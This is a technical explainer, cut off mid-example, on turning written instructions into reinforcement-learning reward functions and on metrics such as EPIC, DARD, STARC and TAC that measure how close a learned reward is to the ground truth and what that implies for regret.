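# Rewards learned from written instructions: does a closer reward function train a better policy?

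## How does a written instruction become a reward function, and what is then measured?

Reinforcement learning is a type of machine learning in which an agent, such as the software that controls a robot, learns by trial and error. A reward function gives each step of the agent's behaviour a numerical score, and training adjusts the agent to increase its total score. Designers use the reward function to specify the behaviour they want, but good reward functions are hard to write. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which 92% of researchers and practitioners said they designed rewards by manual trial and error, and 89% said the results were sub-optimal.

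Many researchers now try to replace that labour with ordinary language. A person writes down what the robot should do, and a language model, or a model that handles both text and images, helps turn the instruction into a reward. Researchers often report that a new method brings the reward closer to the true one, but this doesn't establish whether the closer reward also trains a better robot.

### The parts of a reinforcement learning problem

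In a task from *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026), a simulated humanoid robot must walk to a package, stand behind it, keep contact with it and push it to a goal location. This task will be the example throughout.

At each moment the simulation is in a *state*, which includes the positions and velocities of the robot's joints and of the package. The agent chooses an *action*, here a set of commands to the joints, and the simulator computes the next state. A *transition* consists of a state, an action and the next state. A *trajectory* is a sequence of transitions, and an *episode* is one complete attempt at the task.

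The *reward function* gives a number for each transition. The *return* of a trajectory is the sum

g = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. A *policy* is the rule by which the agent chooses actions. Since chance may enter both the policy and the environment, researchers judge a policy by its expected return, the average of g over the trajectories it produces. An *optimal policy* has the highest expected return that any policy can reach. The *ground-truth reward* is the reward function that stands for what the designer really wants, and the *regret* of a policy is the gap between the best possible expected return under that reward and the policy's own.

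Suppose, with invented numbers, that the ground-truth reward is 10 when the package arrives and −1 for every step on which the package moves while the robot is not touching it. Without discounting, a policy that pushes the package all the way earns 10, which is the maximum. A policy that throws the package, so that it travels untouched for six steps, earns 4 and has a regret of 6. If the reward used in training contains only the 10 for arrival, both policies earn 10 under it, so training does not favor the push. With a discount factor of 0.99, training may even favor the throw, because the reward of 10 is discounted to 7.8 if a thrown package arrives at step 25 and to 6.7 if a pushed one arrives at step 40. Lee and colleagues found that a policy trained on a reward from Eureka, an automated reward-design system, did throw the package.

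A reward for arrival alone is *sparse*. An untrained robot may never bring the package to the goal, in which case every attempt earns zero and the learning algorithm has nothing to learn from. A *dense* reward gives some guidance at every step. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard remedy, which is to replace the yes-or-no test with the negative of a distance between the current state and the goal. Much of the work on language and rewards aims at dense rewards for this reason. A useful training reward may therefore look quite different from the plain statement of the goal.

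### Three routes from words to a reward

One approach is to have a language model write the reward function as a program. *Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) gives the model an instruction such as "push the chair to the marked position", a compact Python description of the objects in the environment, and a list of helper functions. It can also add a worked example, retrieved from a library by its similarity to the new instruction. The model then writes a dense reward function in Python. Running the code exposes syntax and runtime errors, which are returned to the model for correction. This cut the error rate from about 10% to nearly zero. After training, a person can watch videos of the robot and comment in plain words. For example, an instruction for a simulated four-legged robot to lie down did not specify which way up its body should be, and a one-sentence comment resolved the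 ambiguity.

Eureka, the system of Ma and colleagues, automates the revision as well. Its inputs are a sentence describing the task and the source code of the environment, with any existing reward code removed. The search then runs as follows:

1. The language model writes 16 candidate reward functions.
2. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy on each candidate that runs without error.
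3. A *fitness function*, supplied with the task, scores each trained policy.
4. The program keeps the best candidate and compiles a "reward reflection", a text that lists how the fitness and each component of the reward changed in the course of training.
5. The language model takes the best candidate and this text as input and writes 16 new versions. It may change a coefficient, rewrite a term or add a new one.

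The search lasts five iterations, and Ma and colleagues repeat it five times for each task, so a single task can take up to 400 training runs. Eureka looks for the reward R that maximises F(A(R)), where A(R) is the policy that the learning algorithm produces from R and F is the fitness function. Eureka therefore selects a reward by the fitness of the policy it trains, and the expression does not include the distance between R and the ground-truth reward.

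Reward functions written from the same instruction can train policies that differ widely in success rate. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) reports one iteration of Eureka on a simulated robot arm that had to press a button. The language model wrote eight reward functions from the same task description, and all eight passed the code checks. The policies trained on them had success rates ranging from 0% to 89%.

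For the package task, Lee and colleagues use a similar loop, but the judge is a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text together. The VLM splits the instruction into seven subtasks and writes a reward with a component for each. After training, it scores videos of the policy on each subtask. At one stage the robot was pushing the box by leaning its torso on it. The revised code multiplied the reward for moving the box forward by the weaker of the left-hand and right-hand contact signals, so a push without both hands earned nothing from that component.

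Another route dispenses with code and uses a VLM as the reward function itself. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, take CLIP, a model that converts sentences and pictures into lists of numbers (vectors) in a common space, where a picture and a fitting caption lie close together. The inputs are one sentence, for instance "a humanoid robot kneeling", and a rendered image of the current state. The reward is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

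R(s) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

where u is the vector of the sentence and v the vector of the image. Nobody has to collect data or fit a reward model. Rocamonde and colleagues sharpen the signal with a second, neutral sentence such as "a humanoid robot", which lets them discount features of the image that have nothing to do with the difference between the neutral state and the goal. *RoboReward* (2026) represents a more recent form of the idea, in which researchers fine-tune a VLM to predict from the video of an episode how far the robot got with its task. All such rewards depend on what a camera can show. A picture of a humanoid bent over a package may fit the instruction equally well whether its hands are pressing on the box or hovering beside it.

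The remaining route fits a reward function to judgements or examples of behaviour, with a language model to supply or interpret them. Its basis is the method of Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. People watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and said which they preferred. A neural network then learned a reward that would explain their choices under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons:

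P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))]

Here R(A) is the sum of the learned rewards over clip A. The prediction depends only on the difference between the two sums. If a clip of the robot pushing the package totals 3 and a clip of it throwing the package totals 1, the model predicts that a person will choose the push 88% of the time. If the totals are equal, it predicts 50%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win. Training adjusts the network to minimise the cross-entropy loss, which makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. The comparisons don't fully determine the reward, because adding the same constant to the reward of every step changes no prediction when the clips are equally long. Christiano and colleagues therefore rescale the learned reward to a mean of zero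 and a fixed spread before they train the policy on it.

When a model takes over the judging, it compares outcomes against a written instruction. *RL-VLM-F* (2024) gives a vision-language model (VLM) a written goal and pairs of images from the robot's own attempts. The VLM first describes how well each image meets the goal, then uses that description to name the better one. The reward function is learned from these labels while the policy is still training. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) uses no real attempts. Language models propose a handful of measurable features for a task such as setting pandemic restrictions, and another model, given a written specification of the objectives, compares imagined outcomes that differ in those features. These comparisons determine a weight for each feature, and the reward is the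 weighted sum of the features. For labels from a language model, the method drops the Bradley–Terry assumption of random error and looks for weights that satisfy every comparison.

Rewards can also be learned from demonstrations instead of comparisons, but a single demonstration is compatible with many rewards. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a person guiding a robot arm that carries a mug along a curved path. The person may have wanted to keep the mug away from the laptop, or close to the human, or both, or may have preferred curved paths. The method learns from demonstrations paired with instructions. A language model marks which of the 19 numbers in the state matter for the instruction, and training penalises the reward function if it responds to the others. If the instruction is only "Stay away", the model compares the demonstration with the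 shortest path to infer what the person meant to avoid. The learned reward function takes the instruction as an input, so one network covers many preferences.

### Three levels at which to report a result

Every method produces a *learned reward*, which stands in for the ground truth during training. Researchers can report its quality at three levels.

*Reward similarity* is agreement between the learned reward and the ground truth, computed without training a policy. *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (2026) compares predicted rewards for language goals with the true ones by EPIC distance, which runs from 0 to 1 and ignores differences that cannot change the optimal policy. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC), a correlation between the two rewards' rankings of the same trajectories, and compute it on 500 of them. They trained no policies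 on their learned rewards, so the usefulness of those rewards for training is untested. They explain that training in their environments took substantial resources and that they could not obtain optimal policies. They also say openly, as few papers do, that they aimed for a reward aligned with the ground truth rather than one that can train a policy.

To measure *ground-truth return*, the researcher trains a policy on the learned reward and then scores its behaviour with the true one. Rocamonde and colleagues call this the most popular way to evaluate reward models. By Christiano and colleagues' standard, the policy should ideally earn nearly as much as one trained directly on the true reward.

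*Success rate* is the share of episodes that pass a yes-or-no test of completion, but papers use different tests. In *SOLE-R1* (2026), an episode counts as a success if the condition holds at any single moment, so briefly lifting an object is enough. For humanoid poses, Rocamonde and colleagues count an episode as a success only if a human rater judges that the robot performs the task for at least half of the time steps. A robot that kneels for a second and then falls over would pass the first kind of test and fail the second, so success rates from different papers are seldom comparable.

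The meaning of "ground truth" also varies between papers. Xie and colleagues use it for the dense reward that experts wrote for a benchmark. Ma and colleagues use it for the fitness function, which in their 20 two-handed manipulation tasks is a test of success, so the ground-truth return and the success rate are almost the same number there. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* distinguishes the intended behaviour, the reference reward that comes with the environment, and the score that the benchmark gives a trained policy. A learned reward can closely match the reference reward and have all its faults.

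A gain in reward similarity may not always lead to a higher ground-truth return or a higher success rate, so the question is when it leads to each. A similarity measure compares two rewards over transitions or trajectories that the researcher has chosen, but training pushes the policy towards whatever scores highest under the learned reward, which the comparison may hardly have covered. A higher return can also leave the success rate unchanged. If a better reward turns the throwing policy of the invented example into the pushing one, the ground-truth return rises from 4 to 10, but a test that checks only where the package ends up gives the same result for both.

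### Why benchmarks have a ground truth and real tasks lack one

Measuring any of this exactly requires a ground truth. Similarity is measured against a true reward, return is the sum of true rewards, and a success rate depends on an agreed test of success. Benchmarks are designed to supply the true reward or the test, and researchers often use the true reward to simulate the human as well. Christiano and colleagues ran some of their experiments with a synthetic judge that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. Hwang and colleagues built 242 artificial users by marking each of five features, such as distance from a laptop, as something to seek, avoid or ignore. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had a language model write the specification from a summary of the true reward.

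In that last experiment, the researchers began with a reward function and derived the instruction from it, so the instruction had a correct translation. In practice, a person who wants a package moved begins with the instruction and may never have decided how heavily to penalize a moment of lost contact. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that no ground-truth reward function would exist in real use, and Christiano and colleagues say that the case without one is where their method would be useful in practice.

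Researchers can evaluate a trained policy without the true reward. People can watch videos of it, as they did for six locomotion tasks in the work of Xie and colleagues, or a VLM can rate the videos, as in the work of Lee and colleagues. Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, object that Eureka depends on a fitness function that somebody must define beforehand, and they have language models derive the performance measures from a description of the system and the task. Each of these methods introduces its own errors and evaluates behaviour after training. A similarity score still requires the true reward, so anyone who picks a reward-learning method for its high similarity is relying on results from benchmarks where somebody had already written the true reward down.

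## How is the similarity of two reward functions measured?

Training a policy on a learned reward is an unreliable way to test that reward. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) point out in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that a policy may do badly because the reward is wrong or because the learning algorithm failed to optimise it. A good result can also hide an error in the reward. To adapt their example to the package, suppose the user wants it at the goal and would rather see it untouched than broken, but the learned reward ranks a broken package above an untouched one. In training, the robot delivers the package and nobody notices the error. If something later blocks the way to the goal, the robot breaks the package. Comparing the learned reward directly with the user's could reveal the error before training, but this comparison is harder than it seems.

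### Why subtraction misleads

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) shows that the obvious measure, the mean squared difference between two rewards over many transitions, can be badly misleading. Multiplying a reward function by a thousand puts it very far from the original by this measure, though both rank all policies the same way. The measure is also almost zero between a tiny multiple of the ground-truth reward and the negative of that multiple, even though these two rank all policies in opposite orders.

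Scale is the simpler part of the problem. The other part is *potential-based shaping*. A designer picks a function Φ, the potential, which gives every state a number, and changes the reward to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s is the state before the action a, s′ the state after it and γ the discount factor. Take a corridor of three cells, left (L), middle (M) and goal (G). At each step the robot moves to a neighbouring cell or stays where it is. The sparse reward is 1 for every step that ends in G and 0 otherwise. With γ = 0.9 and potentials of 0, 1 and 2 for the three cells, the shaped reward looks quite different:

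| Transition | Sparse reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| L → L | 0 | 0 |
| L → M | 0 | 0.9 |
| M → L | 0 | −1 |
| M → M | 0 | −0.1 |
| M → G | 1 | 1.8 |
| G → M | 0 | −1.1 |
| G → G | 1 | 0.8 |

A robot that walks from L to G and stays there for ever has a return of 9 under both rewards. Under the shaped reward, a robot that paces between L and M gains 0.9 on the way out and loses 1 on the way back, which discounting reduces to 0.9, so pacing earns nothing under either reward. In general, the potential of each later state is added once and subtracted once. Only the potential of the starting state remains, so the shaped return equals the original return minus Φ(s₀). This difference is the same for every policy from a given start, so the best policy stays the best. The shaped reward is still easier to learn from, because the robot earns something as soon as it moves from L to M.

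Subtracting one reward from another gives the wrong similarity ranking in this case. Over the seven transitions, the root-mean-square difference between the sparse and the shaped reward is 0.73. A reward of zero everywhere is closer to the sparse reward, at 0.53, although a robot can learn nothing from it. A reward of −0.1 for each step that ends in G is also closer, at 0.59, although it trains the robot to stay away from the goal.

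Gleave and colleagues call two rewards equivalent if one can be turned into the other by multiplying it by a positive number and adding potential-based shaping. Equivalent rewards have the same optimal policies whatever the physics of the environment and wherever the agent starts. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that any other added term changes the optimal policy for some reward in some environment. A useful distance should be zero between equivalent rewards.

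### EPIC, step by step

The Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC, of Gleave and colleagues begins by *canonicalising* each reward, which means replacing it with a standard version that all its shaped variants share:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here E means an average, A is a random action, and S and S′ are independently drawn states. The term −R(s, A, S′) subtracts the average reward for leaving s. Shaping lowers both that average and the transition's own reward by Φ(s), so the subtraction cancels the effect. Shaping also raises the transition's reward by γΦ(s′), where s′ is the state reached, but it lowers the term γR(s′, A, S′) by the same amount. The term −γR(S, A, S′) has the same value for every transition. It removes any constant added to the reward, along with what remains of the average potential.

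In the corridor, with each cell equally likely, the average shaped reward is 1.23 for leaving L, 0.23 for leaving M and −0.77 for leaving G, and the overall average is 0.23. For the step from M to G the canonical value is

1.8 + 0.9 × (−0.77) − 0.23 − 0.9 × 0.23 = 0.67

Under the sparse reward, all these averages are 0.33, so the same step gets 1 + 0.30 − 0.33 − 0.30 = 0.67. Under both rewards, every step that ends in G gets 0.67 and every other step gets −0.33.

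EPIC then compares the canonical rewards over a sample of transitions by their Pearson correlation ρ, which measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. The EPIC distance is the *Pearson distance* between them:

D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

Multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change its correlation with another reward, so the distance doesn't depend on the scale of either. The distance is 0 when ρ is 1, and 1 when ρ is −1. The values in between are not intuitive. A distance of 0.1 corresponds to a correlation of 0.98, a distance of 0.5 to a correlation of 0.5, and a distance of 0.71 to no correlation. In the corridor, the distance between the sparse and the shaped reward is 0. Without canonicalisation, their correlation over the seven transitions would be 0.72 and their distance 0.37.

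The researcher must choose the weighted sample of transitions, called the *coverage distribution*. Gleave and colleagues tested the effect of this choice in a maze where a point must travel around a wall to a goal. Their Mirage reward equals the ground truth everywhere except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it gives a higher reward than at the goal. The EPIC distance from Mirage to the ground truth was 0.017 on transitions from a policy that acts at random, and below 0.001 on transitions from an expert policy that goes straight to the goal. Both distances were smaller than those of a reward learned from preferences, which were 0.069 and 0.100 respectively. Mirage's distance rose to 0.40 on transitions from a mixture of the random and expert policies, because only the mixture went past the wall often enough to reach the spot.

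Mirage is an extreme case that the researchers designed to break the method. For the four rewards they learned from data, the distances changed by less than a factor of two between these coverage distributions, and the ranking of the rewards stayed the same. They advise covering all plausible transitions broadly without putting weight on impossible ones. But an EPIC distance is defined only relative to a coverage distribution, so two papers that use different distributions report different quantities.

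### Rewards that depend only on the state reached

The CLIP reward from the previous section scores a picture of the current state, so it does not depend on the action or on the state before it. Rocamonde and colleagues prove that EPIC becomes much simpler in this case. If R depends only on s′, then each of the three averages in the canonicalisation formula is an average over the same random state S′, and

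C(R)(s′) = R(s′) + γE[R(S′)] − E[R(S′)] − γE[R(S′)] = R(s′) − E[R(S′)]

If two rewards depend only on the state the agent reaches, canonicalisation only subtracts a constant from each. A constant does not affect a correlation, so the EPIC distance between the two rewards is the Pearson distance between their raw values. This is expected, because shaping can make two such rewards differ only by a constant. Shaping subtracts the potential of the state the agent leaves, so a shaped reward also depends on that state unless the potential is the same everywhere.

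Rocamonde and colleagues go one step further for tasks in which the ground truth is 1 in goal states and 0 elsewhere. The correlation is then

ρ = (σ_true / σ_CLIP) × (mean CLIP reward in goal states − mean CLIP reward in other states)

where σ is the standard deviation, a measure of spread. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot kneels in 20% of the pictures, so that σ_true is 0.4, and that the CLIP reward averages 0.30 for kneeling and 0.25 otherwise, with a standard deviation of 0.04. The correlation is 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 and the distance is 0.5. For such tasks, EPIC therefore measures how well the model separates goal states from the rest.

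A reward can lead the robot to the goal and still be some distance from the sparse reward. In the corridor, a reward of 0, 0.5 and 1 for reaching L, M and G has the same optimal policy as the sparse reward and guides the robot better, but its EPIC distance from the sparse reward is 0.26 when the three cells are weighted equally. This distance reflects a real difference, which could change the optimal policy in another environment. Suppose the robot had to choose between a sure place in M and a gamble with a 40% chance of G and a 60% chance of L. The gamble would be the better choice under the sparse reward, and the sure place would be better under the graded one. Gleave and colleagues describe a similar pair of rewards in a small grid world. The two are 0.27 apart and have the same best route if every move succeeds, but different ones if the agent may slip. Rewards at zero distance are therefore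 guaranteed to have the same optimal policy, but rewards at a positive distance may share one too.

The distance also depends on which states are sampled. For the kneeling robot, Rocamonde and colleagues collected pictures from successive stages of the training run that reached the highest CLIP reward with their largest model, and one of the researchers labelled each picture as kneeling or not. A smaller model might reward a strange pose that never appeared in that run, and the distance would not reflect this.

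### Using the physics of the environment

EPIC draws S and S′ independently, so it computes rewards for transitions that cannot occur. In the corridor, the average for leaving L includes a jump straight from L to G, with a shaped reward of 2.8. This is harmless when the reward is a formula, but a learned reward is a neural network that was not trained on such jumps, so its output for them may be arbitrary. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot that teleports across a room.

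Their measure, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), keeps the Pearson distance and changes the averages:

C_T(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)]

S′ is now a state that the agent could reach from s in one step, and S″ is one that it could reach from s′ in one step. Shaping cancels as before. From L, the average includes only staying in L and moving to M. The last term can still include an impossible step, because S″ follows from s′ and not from S′. For the move from M to G, for example, S′ may be L and S″ may be G, which gives a step directly from L to G. These impossible steps are much closer to real transitions than those in EPIC, and Wulfe and colleagues found that they did little harm in their experiments.

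DARD needs a simulator or a learned model of how the environment responds to actions, and it assumes that the environment will respond the same way in deployment. It also works poorly when the simulation advances in small steps and the reward varies smoothly, as the negative distance to a goal does, which is a problem for robotics. All the transitions within reach of a state then have nearly the same reward, so subtracting their average leaves mostly the reward model's noise. Wulfe and colleagues advise against using DARD in such environments.

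Skalse and colleagues generalise the idea to a family of distances called STARC, for Standardised Reward Comparison. Each distance is computed by canonicalising both rewards, dividing each by its size, and measuring the distance between the results. Canonicalisation must also remove what they call *S′-redistribution*, which changes the rewards for an action's possible outcomes but keeps their average the same. For example, suppose a push has an even chance of leaving the package on a mark or just short of it. One reward function gives 2 on the mark and 0 short of it, and another gives 1 in either case. The average reward for the push is 1 under both, so the two functions rank all policies alike as long as those odds hold. Two reward functions order all policies identically in a given environment exactly when they differ only by positive scaling, potential-based shaping and S′-redistribution.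 EPIC and DARD do not remove S′-redistribution, so strictly speaking they are not STARC metrics.

One canonicalisation that does remove it is

c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)]

where S′ is the random next state after taking action a in s, and V(s) is the expected return from s under some fixed policy. The average over S′ removes the redistribution. Shaping lowers V(s) by Φ(s), just as it lowered the returns in the corridor, so the terms in V cancel it. The aim of this stricter definition was to guarantee limits on regret. In exchange, a STARC distance holds for one environment, while EPIC is designed to hold for any.

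### Comparing rankings instead of numbers

EPIC, DARD and STARC all need the ground-truth reward. To do without it, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, compare the order in which a reward ranks trajectories with the order that a person gives. Their Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC) is a standard rank correlation, Kendall's tau-b:

TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

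P is the number of pairs of trajectories that the reward function and the person rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward function, and Y₀ is the number tied only in the person's ranking. A second reward function can replace the person, as in the work of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues.

Muslimani and colleagues illustrate this with a self-driving car. A reward gives 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A driver who crashes one time in ten has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward ranks this driver above a parked car, but most people would prefer the parked car. The four options (a safe trip, a parked car, a crash and this driver) form six pairs. The reward and the person agree on five and disagree on one, so TAC is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Ties lower the score less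 than reversals do. If a person ranks pushing the package above throwing it, and throwing it above doing nothing, a reward that depends only on arrival gives the push and the throw the same value. Then P is 2, X₀ is 1, and TAC is 2/√6, or 0.82.

TAC depends only on order, so rescaling cannot change it, but shaping can. In the corridor, going directly to the goal earns 9 from L and 10 from M under the sparse reward. Under the shaped reward both earn 9, because shaping subtracts the potential of the starting state, which is 1 for M. Muslimani and colleagues prove that shaping leaves TAC unchanged if and only if the trajectories within each pair share the same distribution of starting states. Their proof covers tasks without an end. In a finite episode, the potential of the final state also affects the return. Gleave and colleagues had earlier found the same problem when they correlated the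 returns of whole episodes. With random starts, that method gave a distance of 0.56 between two equivalent rewards.

A person can rank only a small number of trajectories. In a grid world, Muslimani and colleagues found that scores from 12 trajectories correlated highly with scores from the full set of 1,200. They chose trajectories that behaved differently by taking them from agents partly trained on different rewards. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) also turns the coefficient into a training objective. It replaces the count of agreements with the average of y·tanh(α(g₁ − g₂)), where g₁ and g₂ are the two returns and y is 1 if the person preferred trajectory 1 and −1 if not. As α grows, each term approaches 1 for an agreement and −1 for a disagreement. A reward trained this way should score well on its own training pairs, so it needs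 to be tested on new ones.

Wang, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*, argue that pairs of good and bad trajectories are too easy to tell apart. Their Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient (PPAC) adds policies of intermediate quality. The method starts from pairs in which the preferred trajectory comes from an expert and the rejected one from a weaker policy. One algorithm imitates the weaker policy, and another uses the expert's trajectories to estimate how good each action is if the expert takes over afterwards. The method then shifts the weaker policy towards the better actions in small steps, which produces a series of policies whose ranking is known without a ground-truth reward. It also ranks these policies by their average return under the candidate reward, separately for each starting state. PPAC is the Spearman correlation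 between the two rankings, averaged over the starting states. Rescaling or shaping the candidate reward does not change PPAC.

Wang and colleagues tested the measures on rewards of known quality in a grid world where the agent has to fetch a key and open a door. PPAC was 0.98 for the ground truth and for a shaped version of it, 0.64 when they added a small bonus for an irrelevant goal, 0.48 when the bonus was large, and −0.94 for a constant reward. TAC was 1.0 for all of them except the constant reward. The comparison is somewhat unfair to TAC, because it was computed from only expert and mediocre trajectories, not the varied set its inventors recommend. The STARC distance between the ground truth and its shaped version was 1.32. By definition it should be zero, so the error must come from the estimation or the implementation, which a proof of invariance does not rule out.

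PPAC has to run policies in the environment, and it assumes that the expert is optimal under the unknown true reward. With few trajectories, the estimate of the expert's actions may be poor, and then the guarantee that each policy improves on the previous one no longer holds. Wang and colleagues also say that a high score is evidence for a reward only within the range of the trajectories supplied.

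### Cheaper measures for rewards from vision-language models

Papers on vision-language rewards often use simpler scores. *Pairwise accuracy* is the share of pairs in which the learned reward gives the higher value to the item with the higher true reward. Guessing gives 50%. Roy, Barbeau and colleagues (2025) compute it for a simulated robot arm in *Revisiting the Learning Objectives of Vision-Language Reward Models*, using 10,000 pairs of moments per task from random and sub-optimal attempts. When there are no ties, Kendall's tau, a measure of rank correlation, is one less than twice the accuracy, so an accuracy of 65% corresponds to a tau of only 0.30.

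*Value-order correlation* (VOC) can be computed from a collection of successful robot videos, without the true reward. *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners* (2024) introduced it. The reasoning is that an expert makes steady progress, so a good model should give higher values to later frames of an expert's video. VOC is the rank correlation between the predicted values and the order of the frames. If a model gives five successive frames the values 0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9, one neighbouring pair is out of order and VOC is 0.9. *TOPReward* (2026) computes VOC on 33 datasets, with 20 episodes from each.

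A model could score a perfect 1 by raising its estimate with each frame, whatever the video shows. The method from the 2024 paper shuffles the frames so the model can't rely on their order. *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a test in which the video runs backwards and the predicted progress should fall. It combines the forward and backward scores in a harmonic mean, which is high only if both scores are high.

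The two scores can disagree sharply. Roy and colleagues trained the same vision-language model with several different objectives and tested each version on tasks left out of training. For opening a drawer, one version had a VOC of 0.80 but an accuracy of 48%, slightly worse than guessing, so it followed an expert's progress well but could not rank poor attempts. For opening a door, another version, judged from a single camera, had an accuracy of 65% but a VOC of −0.42, so it tended to rate the expert's later frames below the earlier ones. Roy and colleagues conclude that a reward model should do well on both scores.

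Neither pairwise accuracy nor VOC accounts for shaping. In the corridor, the shaped reward is 0.9 for the step from L to M and 0.8 for staying in G, while the sparse reward is 0 and 1. The two rewards rank these steps in opposite order, so pairwise accuracy would count the pair as an error even though the rewards are equivalent. On the expert's path from L to M to G, followed by one step of staying in G, the shaped rewards are 0.9, 1.8 and 0.8, which gives a VOC of −0.5. VOC suits models that estimate task progress, and a low VOC for single-step rewards is only weak evidence that the rewards are wrong.

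Yu and colleagues recommend combining several kinds of evaluation. The table lists what each measure can contribute.

| Measure | What it needs | Differences it ignores | Behaviour it looks at |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC | Ground-truth reward, sample of transitions | Positive scaling, added constants, potential-based shaping | Everything in the coverage distribution, good or bad; its averages include impossible transitions |
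| DARD | As EPIC, plus a model of the environment | As EPIC | The coverage distribution and what lies one or two steps from it |
| STARC | Ground-truth reward, model of the environment | Positive scaling, potential-based shaping, S′-redistribution | All reachable behaviour if computed exactly, otherwise the sample |
| TAC | Trajectories ranked by a person or by a ground-truth reward | Size of the gaps between returns; shaping only if starting states match | The ranked trajectories, good and bad if chosen for variety |
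| PPAC | Pairs of expert and weaker trajectories, access to the environment | Size of the gaps between returns, potential-based shaping | Policies on a path from mediocre to expert |
| Pairwise accuracy | Pairs labelled by true reward | Size of the gaps, but not shaping | Whatever pairs the researcher picks; random and sub-optimal attempts in the work of Roy and colleagues |
| Value-order correlation | Videos of experts | Size of the gaps, but not shaping | Good behaviour only |

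## Does a closer reward function guarantee a better policy?

A closer reward function guarantees a better policy only in a weak sense. Gleave and colleagues proved that regret falls to zero as the EPIC distance does, and Skalse and colleagues proved a stronger result for STARC. Wulfe and colleagues proved no such theorem for DARD. Under the EPIC and STARC theorems, a reward close to the ground truth can still train the worst possible policy, and one far from it can train a perfect policy.

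### The EPIC regret bound

The theorem of Gleave and colleagues concerns two policies, one optimal for the ground-truth reward R and one optimal for the learned reward. The regret of the policy that is optimal for the learned reward satisfies

regret ≤ 16 · K · ‖R‖₂ · D / (1 − γ)

D is the EPIC distance between the two rewards. ‖R‖₂ is the root-mean-square size of the ground-truth reward over the coverage distribution. It puts the bound on the same scale as the regret, since doubling every reward doubles both. The factor 1/(1 − γ) is the total weight of all time steps, which is 10 for a discount factor γ of 0.9 and 100 for 0.99. The bound includes this factor because a policy can repeat the same error at every step.

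K measures how far a policy may concentrate on transitions that the coverage distribution rarely samples. For both optimal policies, the probability of making any given transition at any time step must be at most K times that transition's weight in the coverage distribution. If one particular throw of the package makes up a millionth of the coverage distribution, and the trained robot always makes that throw at its tenth step, K must be at least a million. If the coverage distribution leaves the throw out, no value of K is large enough and the theorem doesn't apply.

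With a uniform coverage distribution, K is at most the number of states squared times the number of actions. For a grid of 100 cells with four moves, this limit is 40,000. K is smaller when the coverage distribution resembles the two policies' behavior, but a researcher who wants to avoid training a policy doesn't know how the trained policy will behave.

The number 16 comes from the steps of the proof:

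1. Take one policy and compare its returns under the two rewards. At each time step, the expected difference is at most K times the average absolute difference between the rewards over the coverage distribution. Summing over time gives the factor 1/(1 − γ).
2. The learned reward may underrate the truly best policy and overrate the one it leads to. The error can therefore count twice, which gives a factor of 2.
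3. The average absolute difference is never larger than the root-mean-square difference. The EPIC distance is half the root-mean-square difference between the rewards after canonicalisation and rescaling, which gives another factor of 2.
4. To return to the original scale, the proof multiplies by the size of the canonicalised ground truth. This can be up to four times ‖R‖₂, which gives a factor of 4.

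The proof assumes finitely many states and actions. In a continuous environment, the path of a single policy can have zero weight in the coverage distribution, so the reward along that path could change arbitrarily without affecting the distance. Gleave and colleagues exclude this by assuming that both rewards are smooth, so that nearby transitions have similar rewards. They replace K with a measure of how far the coverage distribution's weight would have to move to match the policy's transitions. A learned reward with a sharp spike satisfies the smoothness condition only with a very large constant, which weakens the bound.

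The theorem is still useful because it holds for any physics and any starting state, provided that K covers the transitions the policies make there. A training run shows the regret in only one environment.

### A reward that is nearly right and a reward that is mostly wrong

Suppose a robot makes a single choice that determines where the package ends up. The coverage distribution gives equal weight to each of 100 possible positions. The ground-truth reward is 1 for the 50 positions inside the goal area and 0 for the 50 outside it.

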